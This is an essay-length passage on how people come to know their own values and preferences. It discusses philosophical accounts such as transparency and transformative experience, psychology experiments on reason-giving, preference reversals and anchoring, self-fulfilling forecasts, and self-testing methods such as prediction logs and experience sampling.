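Cassam objects to Moran's account on the grounds that people often don't want what they judge they ought to want. The transparency method would always work for a creature he calls *homo philosophicus*, but it doesn't always work for human beings. A man can be sure that a spider is harmless and still be terrified of it, and if he answers "Am I afraid?" by asking whether there is anything to fear, he will get the wrong answer. Cassam adds that the substitute question can be harder than the original. Someone ordering ice cream can usually say that she wants vanilla, but would struggle to say whether she ought to want it.

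Moran's best answer is that transparency is a standard that people's attitudes should meet but sometimes don't. The man who fears the spider has failed to meet it, and he recognises this when he calls his fear irrational. But people can't fail to meet it all the time. If a person's conclusions about what is worth wanting didn't generally settle what she wanted, she would have no reason to deliberate, because she would reach a conclusion and then have to wait to see whether it affected what she wanted.

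This seems right, but it shows only that deliberation must often work, and a person can't tell from it whether her own deliberation has worked. A man who has concluded that he no longer resents his brother has to check this by noticing how he feels when his brother calls, because going over the reasons again will lead him to the same conclusion.

Lawlor objects that Moran conflates the question of what a person wants with the question of what to want. Katherine can set aside whether a second child is affordable or good for her son and still ask whether she wants one. She may conclude that she wants one but shouldn't have one. She may even need to know what she wants before she can decide what to pursue.

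### What emotions reveal

If people infer their values, their emotions should be among their best evidence. Stichter and Fridland, in *Emotional Self-Knowledge* (2025), explain why by treating emotions as embodied appraisals, which involve bodily changes and register how a situation bears on a person's goals, values and concerns. A person can therefore infer her emotion from her bodily sensations, and then infer from the emotion what she must care about to react that way.

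Suppose the woman reads that the school has moved the concert to the night of a client dinner, and her stomach tightens. She recognises the feeling as dread, which suggests that something she cares about is under threat. To find out what, she could imagine the client cancelling the dinner, and then the school cancelling the concert. If she feels relief only in the first case, because she could then go to the concert, she was probably dreading missing it.

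Each step can go wrong. Her stomach may be tight from too much coffee, or she may have misread the date. Stichter and Fridland use "goal" broadly, to include passing aims as well as lasting standards such as being an honest person. Her dread might come from a promise she made that morning, so a single emotion can't show whether she has a lasting value. They argue that people can become more skilled at noticing and naming their feelings, and cite evidence that this ability is associated with better mental health. That is a good reason to practise, but it doesn't show how accurately skilled people identify their values.

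Emotions are especially useful when they conflict with a person's picture of herself. If she feels a flash of pleasure when a storm cancels the family holiday, she has learned something she would never have concluded by asking what is worth valuing. However, she may have felt pleased only because she was tired.

AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell make a related argument about felt reward in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. People often say that they thought they wanted something, tried it, and found it disappointing. Wentworth and Lorell take this to show that people have only a best guess about their own values, and propose that feelings of reward are the evidence they use to revise it. In their example, someone tries escamoles, enjoys the taste, and starts to think that they are good. He then learns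 that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate. When he learns that they are healthy, he raises it again.

Because reward is only evidence on this view, it can mislead. Many people wouldn't want a device that stimulated their brain's reward system all day, though it would be ideal if reward were what they valued. Wentworth and Lorell can say that the device would only produce false readings, like a room thermometer held over a candle.

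That is a good explanation, but a person has to know which feelings misrepresent what she cares about. The student who scrolls past midnight presumably gets a small reward from every new post. Perhaps she values scrolling more than she admits, or perhaps the reward doesn't reflect what she values. She can't tell which from the feeling of reward alone, so she needs some prior idea of when her feelings are a good guide.

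### A man who believes in honesty and lies

A man might sincerely endorse honesty but tell convenient lies several times a week. He might say he is stuck in traffic when he hasn't left the house, and tell a friend he loved her dreadful play. Does he value honesty?

If he follows Moran, he asks whether honesty is worth valuing. He thinks about trust, and about how much he resents people who deceive him, and concludes that it is. By concluding this, he takes a position that other people can hold him to. When his friend catches him being dishonest, he can't say that approving of honesty is just something his mind does. But if he stops there, he is like the gambler who says his record doesn't count.

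If he follows Lawlor and Cassam, he looks for the best explanation of his lies and his feelings about them. If he is nervous when he might get caught but feels nothing after a lie that nobody could discover, he probably cares more about his reputation than about honesty. If he feels bad even after such a lie, that is some evidence that he cares about honesty for its own sake.

He should also be careful with his excuses. He may say that he praised the play to spare his friend's feelings. That would be a decent reason, but Hubacher Haerle distinguishes a reason that would make sense of an action from one that helped cause it. In a detective story, the gardener may have a motive for the murder even though the butler did it. To check whether kindness moves him, the man can look at lies that spare nobody else's feelings, such as the one about the traffic. If he tells those just as readily, kindness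 can't be the whole explanation.

Endorsing honesty is not enough for him to value it, because a value lasts and guides choices and feelings. His lies don't prove that he lacks the value either, since he may value honesty and still give in to convenience. The evidence might support a more specific answer, that he cares a lot about not betraying people over serious matters and hardly at all about small falsehoods. He would be unlikely to reach that answer by asking what is worth valuing, because he would find it hard to defend the small falsehoods.

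So he can use Moran's method to find out what he is prepared to stand for, and inference to find out what he already cares about. He needs both if he wants to change. As Stichter and Fridland point out, someone trying to become more honest benefits from knowing the circumstances in which he tends to lie.

He can be nearly certain of what he stands for at the moment he decides, because concluding that honesty matters and committing himself to it are hardly separate steps. But that doesn't make him certain that he will still hold the commitment next month, or that it has begun to affect how he feels when he lies.

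Inference does address what he cares about, but its conclusions are only probable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people who value honesty for its own sake would feel bad after an undiscoverable lie, and so would 30% of those who care only about their reputation. If he starts with even odds between the two, feeling bad once raises the probability that he values honesty for its own sake to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. Feeling bad on five occasions would raise it above 99% if each were independent evidence. But they aren't, because a man who feels guilty about everything would feel bad all five times, whether or not he cared about honesty.

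## When examining or predicting a preference changes it

The man who tells convenient lies can count how often he feels bad afterwards, but the count is useful only if counting doesn't change his feelings. If he asks himself after every lie whether he minds, he may begin to mind, or he may ask so often that the question stops meaning anything to him. Similarly, a cold thermometer cools a thimble of hot water while measuring it. In several experiments, asking people about a preference changed it. Some psychologists even think that many preferences don't exist until somebody asks about them.

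### Explaining a taste for jam

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with those of trained tasters. After tasting the jams but before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the rest wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The students who wrote about their studies agreed fairly well with the trained tasters, with a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was only 0.11 for those who gave reasons for liking or disliking the jams. These figures are from The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which comes from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

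Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons changes how much weight people give each attribute. A student who has to give reasons looks for something she can put into words, such as chunkiness, which may have had little to do with her first reaction. She then gives it more weight than before and adopts the opinion her reasons support.

In their other experiment, 243 students chose among university courses, and the opinions of students who had already taken the courses served as the expert view. One group gave reasons, and another rated how much each piece of information mattered. Both groups' choices agreed less with the expert view than those of students who simply read the information. Rating everything seems to do harm in a different way, by making all the information look about equally important, so that the courses look more alike. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Thinking Too Much*,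 the effects were weaker for the students who gave reasons.

Newell and Shanks raise good objections to the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they had to explain tastes they were already forgetting. Five people in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, though five is too few to prove anything. The students' ratings also closely matched their written reasons, perhaps because they expected someone to check.

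A more basic problem is using agreement with experts as the criterion. If the experts like a tart jam and a student likes a sweet one, she can disagree with them without being mistaken about what she likes.

### Posters that people took home

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues judged choices by how satisfied the choosers were a few weeks later. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the experimenter then dropped their answers in a wastebasket. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters anonymously and then picked one to keep while alone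 in the room, which makes it less likely that they were trying to look consistent.

| | Gave no reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction (0 is the average of everyone) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The last row comes from phone calls made an average of 25 days later. A caller who didn't know which group a student was in asked whether she still had the poster, whether she had hung it up, whether she would keep it over the summer, how much she liked it, and what she would sell it for.

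The written reasons suggest why the students' preferences changed. Students gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it, although hardly anyone in the other group wanted one. It is easier to say what is good about a joke than what is good about a Monet. The opinion implied by a student's reasons correlated with her ratings at 0.93 on average. Wilson and colleagues think that once the posters were on the wall, the students forgot their reasons and went back to judging pictures as they usually did.

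The evidence for this last step is thin. Of the 22 students who gave reasons, 14 chose an art poster. About 21 would have done so if they had chosen art posters as often as the others, so the difference in choices comes from about seven people. Those who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied (−0.45), as the theory predicts, but the researchers reached only six of them. Students who gave reasons but chose an art poster were also less satisfied (−0.10) than those who chose one without giving reasons (0.23). A bad choice followed by a return to old tastes doesn't explain that gap. Perhaps writing down the faults of a Monet makes it a little harder to enjoy later, or the gap may be chance.

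### When giving reasons does little harm

Knowing a subject well seems to protect people from this effect. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons were much less satisfied later than those who didn't (−0.54 against 0.21), while among students who had taken more, the gap was small (−0.02 against 0.14). People who know a subject well tend to have consistent opinions about it, so it matters less which of them comes to mind. Wilson and colleagues also point out that people's reasons for liking a can opener are probably the real ones, and that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way. Repeating the analysis doesn't prevent the change, however. In another study, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once.

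Later research has found both harm and benefit. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging advertisements but better at estimating uncertain quantities. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* describes a study in which people first either practised on 30 realistic products, deciding which they would consider buying, or worked through a structured exercise about the products' features. Afterwards, their descriptions of what they wanted were better at predicting which products they would consider a week later. Practising on whole products may help because people see how they react before having to explain it.

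*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* (Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation that could cover both results. The response that comes to mind first fades if a person doesn't act on it, which makes other responses more likely. Deliberation therefore helps when the first response is poor and harms when it is good. Most of the students preferred the Monet or the Van Gogh at first sight, so anything that made them pause was likely to move some of them towards the cats. On this account, their choices show little about how well they reasoned, because the researchers chose the alternatives.

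It doesn't follow that people choose better without thinking. Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported that 60% of people distracted by puzzles picked the best car, compared with 25% of people who thought carefully. But Newell and Shanks describe an experiment with almost 400 participants in which about 60% picked the best option regardless of how they made the choice. *Beauty as a Shortcut?*, which used art postcards and 106 participants, also found no benefit from distraction.

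Political opinions seem more robust than tastes in posters. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the United Kingdom about issues such as the minimum wage and the top rate of income tax. Half of them first explained their views, which raised the typical time they spent on an issue from 6 seconds to 69. Their answers moved neither left nor right on average and were no less polarised. Blumenau surveyed many of the respondents again a few months later, and those who gave reasons had answers about as stable as those who did not. But they gave reasons both times, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that pushed each person the same way on both occasions and different people in opposite directions.

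Suppose the woman who works late lists what she gets from an evening at the office and from an evening at home. A bonus and a promotion are easy to write down. It is harder to describe what she gets from sitting on her daughter's bed while the girl talks about nothing in particular, so the list may make the office look better than it feels to her. But she knows her family far better than most students know Monet. She can reduce the risk by noting how she feels about each evening before she tries to explain why.

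### Prices that depend on the question

In the experiments with jam and posters, people seem to have had a preference that the question changed. In other experiments, it is hard to say what people would have preferred without the question.

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a study in which people chose between bets such as these:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
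- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). Many people chose the safe bet but later, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, put a higher price on the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants (73%) did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Someone who thinks the long shot is worth $6 and the safe bet $4, but prefers the safe bet, could pay $6 for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for $4, ending up with neither bet and $2 less.

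The usual explanation is that the question changes what people attend to. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the $16 prize and don't come down far enough. When they choose between bets, a high chance of winning matters more. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino in 1973. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the effect but reproduced it in 1979.

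People may still have a preference between the bets despite these reversals. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot, which suggests that choices are a better guide to preference than prices. James Cox and Grether later found that reversals became much less common when people priced the bets repeatedly in an auction. Practice may have taught those people what they wanted all along or given them a new preference, and the results would look the same in either case.

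Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 that people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, a finding Armstrong and Mindermann used as an example of an odd human bias. Fifty-five business students wrote the last two digits of their number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that price for each of six goods, and then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest digits would pay $16. The correlations between digits and prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52.

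Still, more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Ariely and his colleagues called this mix of arbitrary prices and consistent rankings "coherent arbitrariness". People seem to know which of two similar things they want more, but have little idea how much either is worth, so an arbitrary number can shift all their prices together.

Attempts to replicate these effects have had mixed results. In 2010, a team in Sweden replicated the effect of arbitrary numbers on prices. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for gambles. Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated another of the 2003 experiments, about payment for listening to unpleasant noises, and found an effect about half as large, which could have been due to chance. A 2021 meta-analysis found a moderate effect overall,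 but results varied widely between studies. So an irrelevant number can probably affect the price people name, but the gap between $16 and $56 comes from comparing groups of about eleven students and is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

Choosing can also change a preference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like an option more after picking it, and liked the rejected one less. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that people with perfectly fixed tastes could produce this result. Suppose a man slightly prefers Rome to Lisbon but, because ratings are noisy, gives both a 6. He picks Rome, and will probably rate it higher next time because he already preferred it. His choice revealed that preference without changing it. Tali Sharot and her colleagues avoided this problem the same year by having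 people make "choices" between holiday destinations they couldn't see. Such choices can't reveal a preference, but people still rated the places they thought they had chosen a little higher afterwards.

### Chater's claim that there is nothing to find

These findings support what psychologists call constructed preference, the idea that people often form a preference while answering a question, using whatever the question brings to mind. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that no hidden beliefs, motives or preferences lie beneath conscious thought. In his view, the brain improvises each answer so quickly and fluently that the answer seems to have been there all along.

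Chater compares people to characters in novels. Readers can argue about whether Anna Karenina really wanted to die, but there is no truth about it beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks a real Anna who examined herself would only have produced more interpretations, each as improvised as the last, though most of us assume she could have found the truth by looking deep enough. If he is right, the woman who asks whether her family really comes first has no existing answer to find.

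But people's preferences are often stable, and different methods can reveal the same ones. In Cash and Oppenheimer's experiment on rental homes, the weights people stated were fairly stable over a day or two and predicted most of their later choices. In 2017, Renato Frey and his colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Questionnaires that asked about risk in different ways agreed well enough to suggest a general willingness to take risks, which was stable over six months. But paid gambles agreed poorly with the questionnaires and with each other, so the stability doesn't extend to every method.

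Chater can explain stability without hidden preferences. He thinks people improvise partly from memories of what they have said and done before, so each answer becomes a precedent for the next. Someone who has ordered the fish for twenty years will probably order it again. This explains habits well, but it is less convincing for things a person hasn't met before, since a baby who spits out her first spoonful of spinach has no precedents to follow. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that people can have a preference even for a product that hasn't been invented yet, in the sense that they will like it once it exists.

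Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a preference. Chater's evidence counts against the idea that people consult a written list in their heads when asked. But a value doesn't have to be stored that way, because someone who improvises can still have lasting patterns. A jazz pianist makes up every solo, yet her listeners may recognise her within a few bars. If the woman would turn down the transfer abroad, grieve over a missed birthday and go home early once she could, then her family matters to her, even if her brain works out each response on the spot. Chater is probably right that introspection can't answer every question about what matters to her. She may have no settled view about how many concerts a promotion is worth, just as the business students had none about the price of a keyboard.

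### Predictions that reach the person they are about

A forecast can disturb even a settled pattern if the person hears it. Suppose the woman's husband tells her each morning how likely she is to leave work at five. Let *p* be the chance he announces and *f(p)* the chance that she leaves at five after hearing it. His announcement is right if the two are equal:

f(p) = p

Suppose a low forecast stings her into proving him wrong, while a high one makes her complacent:

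f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If he says there is no chance, the chance becomes 90%. If he then corrects himself and says 90%, it falls to 36%, and if he says 36%, it rises to 68.4%. Each correction makes the next one necessary, but he gets closer every time, because a change of 10 points in his forecast changes her behaviour by only 6. To find the forecast that confirms itself, he can solve

p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625

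If he announces 56.25%, that is exactly how likely she is to leave at five.

Such a forecast always exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes her chance jump. Because a chance can't be below 0 or above 1, *f(p)* can't be below *p* at *p* = 0 or above *p* at *p* = 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the line *f(p)* = *p* somewhere from 0 to 1, at what mathematicians call a fixed point. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used this reasoning in 1954 to argue that a public forecast doesn't have to defeat itself. Simon's example was an election poll, which may lead some voters to join the winning side and others to help the underdog.

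A single person reacts less smoothly than a crowd of voters. Suppose the woman is so contrary that she always leaves at five when her husband tells her the chance of it is below 50%, and otherwise always stays. The true chance is then 100% if he announces anything below 50%, and zero if he announces 50% or more. So no forecast he announces can be right, however well he knows her.

Real people are rarely so precise. If her chance of leaving fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rose from 49% to 51%, a forecast of exactly 50% would be right, but no more useful than a coin toss. The forecast of 56.25% has the same weakness, because a correct probability can still leave the outcome far from certain.

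There can also be too many correct forecasts. Suppose she tends to live up to what he expects of her:

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

In that case, whichever forecast he announces becomes right, whether it is "you certainly will", "you certainly won't" or "it's fifty-fifty", so he can't look for the right one among them.

The British scientist Donald MacKay made a more general argument in 1960. Suppose an observer who knows everything about the woman's brain writes down a complete description of it, including what she is about to decide. Her beliefs depend on the state of her brain, so if she came to believe the description, her brain would change and the description would be out of date. The observer could allow for this change and write a description that would become accurate if she believed it, but it would be inaccurate if she didn't, so she wouldn't be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concludes that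 there is no complete description of her brain that she would be both right to believe and wrong to reject, even if her brain works like a machine.

MacKay accepts that the observer can predict her perfectly if he doesn't tell her his prediction, and that she may agree afterwards that he was right. The argument therefore limits what others can tell her, not what they can know about her. It also concerns complete descriptions, and most predictions about people are much coarser. If someone tells the woman that she has a 99.99% chance of feeding her daughter tomorrow, she will still feed her. Here *f* is almost flat, because the forecast barely changes what she does. Deep values probably produce many such flat curves, and a person can safely predict her own conduct where they do. Forecasts affect her choice most when she is undecided, and then, as with the gambler's resolution, she can often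 settle what she will do only by deciding.

### Choices that change the standard

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a different obstacle in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, such as what a durian tastes like, and some change what she cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Her best-known example is becoming a parent.

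Suppose the woman had wondered at twenty-eight, before her daughter was born, whether to have a child. Paul argues that she couldn't rely on the usual advice to imagine each future, judge how good it would be, and choose the better one. She couldn't know what it would be like to love this child, so she couldn't judge how good that future would be. Having the child might also change the values by which she judged it.

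The second problem would remain even if she could foresee both futures perfectly. Suppose that by the values she had at twenty-eight, a life without children scores 8 out of 10 and a life with a child scores 4. By the values she would have as a mother, the scores are 3 and 9. She would be glad of whichever life she chose and would think the other a mistake. She could know her present values more accurately and still not know whether they should outweigh her future ones.

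Several philosophers reply that she could have asked other people. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in 2015 that people can choose rationally without knowing what an experience is like, by using evidence about how it turns out for others like them. For example, a patient can sensibly choose an operation she has never had after hearing from fifty people who have had it. The speed-dating experiment suggested that a stranger's report can predict an experience more accurately than one's own imagination can.

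This seems a good answer to Paul's first problem. Parents can tell her how much they slept, whether their marriages suffered, and whether their ambitions faded. They can even tell her how their values changed, so she can learn something about the person she may become. Paul worries that relying on such evidence would mean giving up her own point of view on one of the most personal choices of her life, but she can ask other parents and still care about their answers in her own way.

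Testimony helps much less with the second problem. A father who says that his son was worth everything he gave up is judging by values he gained from having his son. He may be completely sincere, but so may a friend who is glad she never had children. Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves, but he has to leave the size of those weights partly to her. Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like and who one would become. The woman could have answered that question at twenty-eight, though it is not the one she started with.

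Paul's point matters most when values change a great deal. How much they change varies, and many parents still want much of what they wanted before. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and his colleagues reported in 2018 that new mothers came, on average, to care more about security and tradition, but an average can't show whether any of them became a different person in Paul's sense.

### Error, altered facts and missing facts

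When the woman says that her family comes first, she may be wrong about a preference she already has. Perhaps she would still choose her clients if she had the money and the free evenings, and shame keeps her from seeing it. In that case, asking her husband, watching how she feels, and noticing what she does when nobody is pressing her should gradually give her evidence against what she said.

Or she may have been right about her preference until she began to examine it. Listing her reasons may make the office look better to her for a week, or she may hear a forecast that she will stay late and leave at five out of defiance. More questions of the same kind would only disturb her preference further. It is better to record a person's reaction before asking them to explain it, and to keep any forecast about them from them. Researchers can detect the disturbance by comparing people who answered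 the question with similar people who didn't, as Wilson and colleagues did with the posters.

She may also be asking about a preference that isn't settled. If she turns down a promotion when someone describes the lost evenings, accepts it when someone describes the salary, and on reflection thinks neither answer was a mistake, she may have no fixed rate at which she trades evenings for salary. Then even a perfect brain scan or a more honest friend couldn't find one. She can still know that she would give up any job to save her daughter's life, because that answer doesn't change with the wording. For the promotion, she will have to decide how much her evenings are worth, and her decision may make the answer true.

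## Testing self-knowledge on oneself: logs, sampling, thought experiments and blinded trials

Researchers can compare people who answered a question with people who didn't. The woman who says her family comes first has only herself to study, but she can still run tests.

Alicorn (2010), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, described a programme of this kind in *Living Luminously*. She took the word "luminosity" from Williamson but used it for something simpler, self-awareness. For her, a luminous mental state is one that you have and know that you have. (According to LessWrong, more recent posts there tend to say "introspection".) She wanted to build models of herself that would predict what she would think and do in various circumstances.

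The programme starts with recording feelings, behaviour and circumstances together to see which go with which. Thoughts can vanish before anyone has examined them, so Alicorn (2010), in *The Spotlight*, advises writing, drawing or even singing them, and labelling each recurring state. Any label will do, such as "blortrath" for the feeling of having just dropped your ice cream. With labels, a person can notice that she said something she regretted the last time she felt this way. She then reads her notes as if a stranger had written them and tries to predict what the stranger will do next.

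One reader tried this in a public comment. Friends knew the reader as a clown who didn't mind looking ridiculous, but the notes seemed to come from someone who cared a great deal about other people's opinions. The reader was surprised and said the finding still needed confirming. That caution was wise, because anyone writing down private thoughts for an audience is likely to consider what the audience will think of them.

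### What Alicorn could show

Alicorn says she has raised her usual level of happiness, can often get rid of a useless bad mood in moments, and can make herself sincerely like someone. She also says her behaviour confirms her models of herself "a majority of the time", and that other people's conclusions about her typically match those models. She thinks she is more self-aware than average partly because other people can't answer what seem to her easy questions about their own thoughts.

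This evidence is weak because "a majority" could mean 55% or 95%, and she counts a model only after she has stopped adjusting it. A ready answer doesn't show much either, since the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings had ready answers too.

Readers raised the problem at the time and later. When Alicorn asked for reading suggestions for a second edition, one replied that the posts were general self-help with little empirical verification, and that looking for support afterwards would be confirmation bias. She answered that she had hardly any theory to confirm, because the posts were mostly about what worked for her. She said she was looking for contradictions, and that she thought the first edition was pretty bad.

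She had warned from the start that her results might not be typical, and her answer deals with the charge that she generalised from one case. But it doesn't show that her models were accurate even for her. Another reader had already suggested a way to test this. Nobody else can observe what she finds by introspection, but a model built from it predicts her behaviour, and anyone can check the predictions.

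### A log of predictions

A person can test her self-knowledge by writing down what she expects to do or feel, how confident she is, and a date on which she'll score the prediction. It has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "I'll leave by six on at least three days next week" rather than "I'll make more time for my daughter." She should also predict feelings, such as whether she'll still be annoyed on Sunday about missing a dinner.

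Suppose the woman makes 40 predictions at 80% confidence, and 26 come true. If her confidence were accurate, she would expect 40 × 0.8 = 32. The number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(40 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.5

She made 6 fewer correct predictions than expected, a shortfall of about 2.4 standard deviations. Someone whose 80% predictions really came true 80% of the time would do this badly in only about one log in fifty, so she is probably overconfident.

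The size of her overconfidence is harder to estimate. She was right 65% of the time, but with only 40 predictions the 95% band runs from about 50% to 80%. She could start by treating her feeling of "80% sure" as about 65%, and adjust that as the log grows.

Another way to score the log is to take the squared gap between her confidence and what happened, with 1 for a prediction that came true and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. Her average is

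0.65 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.35 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.25

Answering "50%" to every question would also score 0.25, so her overconfidence cancelled the benefit of being right more often than not.

Her result would not be unusual. In 1990, Robert Vallone and his colleagues reported that students who predicted their own actions over the coming months were about 82% confident on average and right about 68% of the time. They did especially badly when they predicted something that most students didn't do. The woman should therefore also record what people like her usually do, and check whether her predictions are more accurate than predictions based on that alone. If she predicts that she will go to work on Monday, she might be right 95% of the time, but a stranger who made the same prediction would be right just as often.

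Forty predictions may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If six of her failures came from one week when a colleague was ill, they are closer to one failure than to six. And she knows what she predicted, so she may leave at six o'clock to keep her score up.

### The price of near-certainty

Near-certainty requires a much longer log than less demanding standards do. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes roughly 300 correct judgements in a row.

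| Error rate to rule out | Correct checks in a row | Time at one check a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 14 months |
| 10% | 29 | about 2½ years |
| 5% | 59 | about 5 years |
| 1% | 299 | about 25 years |

If she makes a single mistake, the last requirement rises to more than 470 checks. Even if her true error rate were 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, she would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without an error.

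She could collect 300 checks on small questions in a year, but she may face a real choice between a promotion and her family only three or four times in her life. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) write in *Reflection Before Action* that people facing decisions such as whether to marry often have no past experience to build on, and that even when they do, circumstances have usually changed.

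### Reports at random moments

Someone studying herself can collect data faster by recording what is on her mind at moments she doesn't choose, since she would tend to choose striking ones. Alicorn (2010), in *Lights, Camera, Action!*, suggests a timer that goes off every half hour or so, because people remember recent thoughts better than old ones. In a story written to accompany the post, a character called Dot arranges to get text messages at random times. She finds that she enjoys television less than she thought, can't stand the man in the next cubicle, and thinks about her ex more than she would have admitted. The story illustrates how the method can catch feelings that would have disappeared into a larger account of her day if she had tried to remember them hours later.

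Hurlburt's beeper, a more demanding version, sounds at random about six times a day. Within a day, an interviewer asks the wearer about the moment just before each beep and tries to separate what she experienced from what she assumes is usually there. Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used the method with 30 students in a study published in 2008. On average, the students were talking to themselves in about a quarter of the samples, but some never did and others did most of the time.

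Ordinary experience sampling leaves out the interview. People answer the same few questions on their phones each time, such as what they are doing and how happy they are. This makes it easy to study thousands of people, but it relies on them to understand the questions in the same way and to know the answers. The interviews address that problem, though a persistent interviewer may lead people towards the answer he expects.

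Either method can correct a general belief about oneself. In a discussion of what thinking feels like, one of Alicorn's readers had expected their own thinking to be mostly words, but on paying attention found mostly images, emotions and concepts. The reader thought their thinking must have changed without their noticing, but the earlier belief may instead have been wrong all along.

Suppose that over two weeks the woman's phone prompts her 50 times at home, and 20 of those times she is thinking about work. Her best estimate is that work occupies 40% of her thoughts at home, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 54%. That may surprise her, but it doesn't show what she values, because people think about what worries them as well as what they love.

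Momentary enjoyment is also different from value. In a 2003 study by Derrick Wirtz and his colleagues, 41 students rated their feelings several times a day during spring break. Their memories of the holiday predicted whether they wanted to repeat it, and the ratings they had made at the time didn't improve the prediction. Their memories may have misled them, but a parent might also record a dull afternoon at a school concert and be right to count it among the best of the year.

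Random prompts also easily miss rare events. If something takes up 1% of the woman's waking life, 84 prompts have about a 43% chance of missing it (0.99 to the power 84). As Alicorn says, looking at a thought changes it. One of her readers found it hard to observe a feeling without asking whether it was good enough.

### Taking the consequences away

None of this shows whether the woman cares about her career for its own sake. Spencer Greenberg's *Intrinsic Values* (2018) offers a more direct test. It defines an intrinsic value as something a person would go on valuing even if it caused nothing else. To apply the test, she imagines her career without its effects and notices whether she still values it.

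Money fails the test for most people, because they wouldn't want it if inflation were so severe that it bought nothing. A very enjoyable experience passes, because it would be odd to object that the person who had it got nothing else out of it.

The woman could imagine becoming a partner in her firm with no rise in pay, no added security, and no one outside the firm knowing. If that doesn't appeal to her, she probably wants the partnership for the pay, security or outside recognition. She may then be in what Greenberg calls a value trap. His example is someone who goes into finance because he associates money with autonomy, and realises after thirty years of overwork that he has given up his autonomy.

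It is difficult to remove every consequence from a thought experiment. Someone may think he values a pile of gold coins for its own sake because he has ruled out spending them, while he still pictures the gold statue of himself he could make from them. Greenberg also warns that answers change with reflection, and perhaps with what a person ate for breakfast, and that liking something isn't the same as valuing it, since a person can love watching kittens play with yarn without wanting to fill the universe with them.

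Other thought experiments compare two imaginary worlds. In one, everybody has 30 units of happiness because a machine constantly convinces them that they are winning the Nobel Prize. In the other, everybody has 29.9 units and mostly accurate beliefs. Someone who prefers the second world seems to value true beliefs for their own sake, though perhaps by as little as a tenth of a unit of happiness. He may also have preferred that world because he imagined the machine breaking down.

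Greenberg also surveyed Americans about 60 possible intrinsic values. The most common of those he reports were feeling happy (74%), the happiness of people they know (69%) and being loved by others (63%). He tried to exclude people who had misunderstood the idea, but he says intrinsic values are really hard to measure and that people should treat the results with caution.

As a partial check, Greenberg found that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, were more likely than others to report values concerning the happiness and suffering of conscious beings. He calls this somewhat validating, but effective altruists might also report those values because their friends approve of such values. Greenberg himself describes this kind of self-deception, such as when people say that they have fun only to avoid burning out. He made a related mistake after reading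 philosophy, when he thought that his values for the world at large came down to happiness and the absence of suffering. He later decided that he had misunderstood his own mind and that he also cared about people believing true things.

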